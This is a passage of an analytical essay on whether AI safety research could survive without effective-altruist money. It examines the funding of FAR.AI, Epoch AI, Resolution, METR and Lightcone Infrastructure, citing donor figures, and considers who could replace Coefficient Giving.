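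If effective-altruist money stopped, FAR.AI would most likely become a much smaller organisation some time in 2028. The announcement describes plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, open a governance team, train over 20 fellows a year and hold a third annual workshop. The description of Coefficient's grant covers most of these plans. FAR.AI has run on far less before, as the earlier grants to it that Longterm Wiki records, from 2023 and 2024, total only about $4 million.

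FAR.AI has also limited how much lost funding companies could replace. In *We are committed to transparency*, it caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its total revenue, to protect its independence. The dollar limit therefore falls as other income falls. With $9 million from other sources, FAR.AI could accept $1 million from developers, but with $900,000 it could accept only $100,000. The cap also applies to charities "acting on behalf of" developers, so FAR.AI would have to decide whether that includes the OpenAI Foundation.

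### Epoch AI's donor list

The same test is easier to apply to Epoch AI because its *Funders* page lists the donor, date and amount of each gift of $70,000 or more since June 2022. These gifts total just over $50 million.

| Class | Donors | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA-rooted | Coefficient Giving, SFF, Jaan Tallinn | $49,091,707 | 98.1% |
| Unclear | Four individuals, Sentinel Bio | $965,000 | 1.9% |
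| Outside | Schmidt Sciences | Not published | Not known |

Coefficient alone gave $47.8 million of the $50 million total, or 95.6%, the same percentage as for FAR.AI. Schmidt Sciences paid for a pilot project on unsolved mathematics problems. Even if it gave $500,000, the maximum in its 2025 call, that would be 1% of the total.

The figures leave out income from contracts. Epoch has done paid work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the British government and an electricity research institute, among others, and aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. It doesn't publish the sums, but says most of its funding comes from grants and donations. Contract work would probably keep part of Epoch running, but it might not pay for the free public data about AI companies that Epoch exists to provide.

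The share of Epoch's listed funding that came from donors other than Coefficient fell from 14% in 2025, when Epoch seemed to be diversifying, to 2% in 2026. Those donors gave less, down from about $1.4 million to $650,000, but the share fell mainly because Coefficient tripled its own giving. Coefficient's latest entry, $22.7 million in October 2026, is a third of the $68 million it has promised Epoch over three years, so it is presumably the first annual payment. At that rate, Coefficient gives Epoch as much in about ten days as SFF gave in all of 2026.

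### Resolution

The British institute, the largest single investment in the field, also has only one funder. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to join it in December 2023 and later became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that he had been wrong to think most of the technical safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, which have the best models and the most computing power. He now thought that company safety teams try only a narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that independent groups might find the ones that work.

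Irving left the institute in 2026 to return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, but remains an adviser. In June, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) reported in issue 461 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that Irving had launched a nonprofit, then called Sequent and now Resolution. Its other founders came from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a small organisation that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn.

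Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants to have principled reasons to believe it will be safe. A company can test a model in situations it controls, but it needs some argument that the model will behave the same way elsewhere. Resolution is looking for such arguments in several branches of theory, and expects AI to do much of the research. Its founders admit that all of these approaches could fail. They plan to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million initially.

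Resolution got $160 million from a single donor, Coefficient Giving, within six weeks of their first conversation. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* breaks the grant into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on successful hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. The full grant is over four times the size of the whole Alignment Project, and the base alone is three times its size. The base is also slightly more than the total of all outside grants identified for 2026, excluding the OpenAI Foundation's, although Resolution will presumably take several years to spend it.

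The institute's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project, left for Resolution just before the second round was due to open. This is another possible reason why that round never happened, though the institute has not said so and the timing could be a coincidence. But money from EA-rooted funders can draw people away from public programmes as well as add to them. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that it will be recruiting the same people as other new organisations. It also doesn't plan to hire people who still need much mentoring.

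Without Coefficient's money, Irving and his colleagues would still have worked on alignment. Some would have stayed in government, and others could have joined an AI company. The founders considered joining a company but argued that company work tends to pull everyone towards the same urgent problems and that, if they find alignment is too hard, "it is easier to be loud from the outside."

### Could the field cope?

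There is a strong case that AI safety research could continue without effective-altruist money. Most of the people who work on making today's models safe probably work for companies or governments, and they have access to models that most nonprofits never see. If every EA-rooted funder closed, Anthropic would still test its next model before releasing it, and the UK's AI Security Institute would still try to break the safeguards.

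The ideas that EA-rooted money paid for would also survive, because developers can keep using them without anyone continuing to fund the groups that produced them. The best example is AI control, which Redwood pioneered. According to Irving, no developer had control measures in place when the British institute began studying them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors based on the idea. Coefficient Giving also supported Cybench, a set of hacking tests from Percy Liang's group at Stanford that developers now use before they release models.

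Outside funders have also brought in economists, cryptographers and pure mathematicians who might never have applied to a fund with roots in effective altruism. A Yale economist, for example, can win a British government grant to work on AI safety, which makes it hard to argue that the field depends on one movement.

Other donors could replace much of the lost money. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund are each rich enough to match Coefficient's giving for decades. Some rich people may not be giving now because Coefficient already pays for the best projects, and they would have a much better reason to give if it stopped.

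At least one nonprofit, METR, has already reduced its dependence on effective-altruist money. It tests advanced AI models, often before their release. Its predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, but METR's donors now include the Pew Charitable Trusts and several foundations outside the effective-altruist network, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

Much of this is right, especially about companies and governments, but the example of AI control also supports the opposite conclusion. Someone had to pay for that research during the years when no developer used it, and a company or ministry that is happy to adopt a finished idea may not have funded the strange early version. Losing EA-rooted money would therefore do little damage at first. Later, some methods would be missing because nobody had developed them, and that loss would be almost impossible to measure.

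METR's success is also unusual. In one reader's view, METR was among five groups that could each make good use of another $10 million. The reader was commenting on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (CG). The grantmaker did not discuss particular groups, but gave several reasons why good organisations can still be short of money, including that they want a wider range of donors and "non-CG money is scarcer than CG money".

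### Why Coefficient wants more funders

Coefficient does not think the field should rely on it. In its October 2025 essay calling for more funders, it wrote that some excellent projects fall outside what Good Ventures will fund, such as conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. If EA-rooted funding stopped, these groups would lose nothing from its largest source, because they already receive nothing from it.

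The source of the money also matters for policy groups, as it doesn't for purchases like laboratory equipment. A politician may dismiss a right-of-centre group if its money comes from the left, and a group that works on European policy benefits from European donors. More money from Coefficient therefore can't fully replace other donors to policy work.

Coefficient Giving also reports that many of its top grantees want no more than a minority of their income from any one source. If a group will take only half of its budget from Good Ventures, each extra dollar from another donor lets it accept about one more from Good Ventures. Epoch is far from meeting such a limit, and few organisations could turn down as much money as it would have had to for the sake of independence. The other donors on its list gave $2.2 million in four and a half years. If Epoch had insisted on raising half its donations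 elsewhere, it could have accepted only $2.2 million from Coefficient, and would have had $4.4 million in total instead of $50 million.

Coefficient also says that a field with one main funder inherits that funder's mistakes. It admits that it was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more valuable, and says it was glad that AISTOF had been paying for some of this work in the meantime.

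For these reasons, Coefficient estimates that it can usually direct other donors to grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. There is some reason to doubt the precise numbers, because Coefficient was advertising its advice to those donors. It advises more than 20 individuals who give to AI safety, and across all causes, it directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Donors like these make the field less vulnerable to losing the Moskovitz fortune, but they do less to make it independent of effective altruism, since the same people still help to choose the grants.

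Losing the grantmakers might hurt more than losing the money. One grantmaker's post describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years, but have too few advisers to find and check projects. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving can expect to direct at least $30 million in the first year. Coefficient's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* attributes many remaining gaps mainly to a lack of promising applications. Its staff now often decide what organisation should exist and then look for someone to start it. Someone who inherited a fortune from Anthropic shares in 2027 could fund Redwood, but would find it much harder to identify a missing organisation and recruit its founder.

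The reader who named METR doubted that good grantmaking is so scarce, pointing out that SFF hires people from the community for a month or two, who move millions of dollars using fairly simple judgements about which groups are good and short of money. If that works, new donors could copy it quickly. The grantmaker replied that SFF mostly responds to applications, whereas creating an organisation takes far more time and knowledge. Both could be right, since a new donor could probably keep the existing nonprofits open without much expertise but would be slower to build new ones.

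### When Good Ventures did leave

A small test of whether other donors step in came in 2024, when Good Ventures decided to leave several causes that made up less than 5% of its annual giving, according to *An update from Good Ventures*. Its money also stopped going to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure — General Support (2023)* describes what seem to have been the last grants, which totaled $2.96 million over two years and included a $370,000 "exit grant".

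In *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, Pollock quotes Lightcone as saying that most Open Philanthropy staff who worked on AI risk still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. Open Philanthropy's money stopped anyway because the donors had the final say. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) continued to give, and Lightcone asked the public for the rest. Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* page showed $1,457,155 raised towards a goal of $2 million.

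Rethink Priorities, a research group, lost money for its work on wild animals and farmed invertebrates. The Navigation Fund agreed to support its insect welfare research through 2026, but other projects had no secure funding, according to *Has your organisation lost funding*. The post also suggests, more speculatively, that Rethink Priorities lost significant money for research on whether digital minds could be sentient. The group found some replacement funding, but no long-term commitments.

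Other donors stepped in, with less money and for shorter periods, and neither organisation closed. But the rest of the movement was still giving at the time, and Lightcone relied on SFF and on readers who already cared about its work. If all effective-altruist money stopped, SFF's funding would stop too, and dozens of organisations would be asking the same few donors for help in the same year.

How much funding would be left would also depend on why the money stopped. If Moskovitz and Tuna changed their minds, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's new millionaires would be as rich as before. If AI companies' shares collapsed, these most likely replacements would lose much of their wealth, along with Tallinn, who invested early in Anthropic. Even Epoch AI keeps part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks. The main remaining funders whose money did not depend directly on those share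 prices would be governments, which have so far offered little of the general support that nonprofits need.
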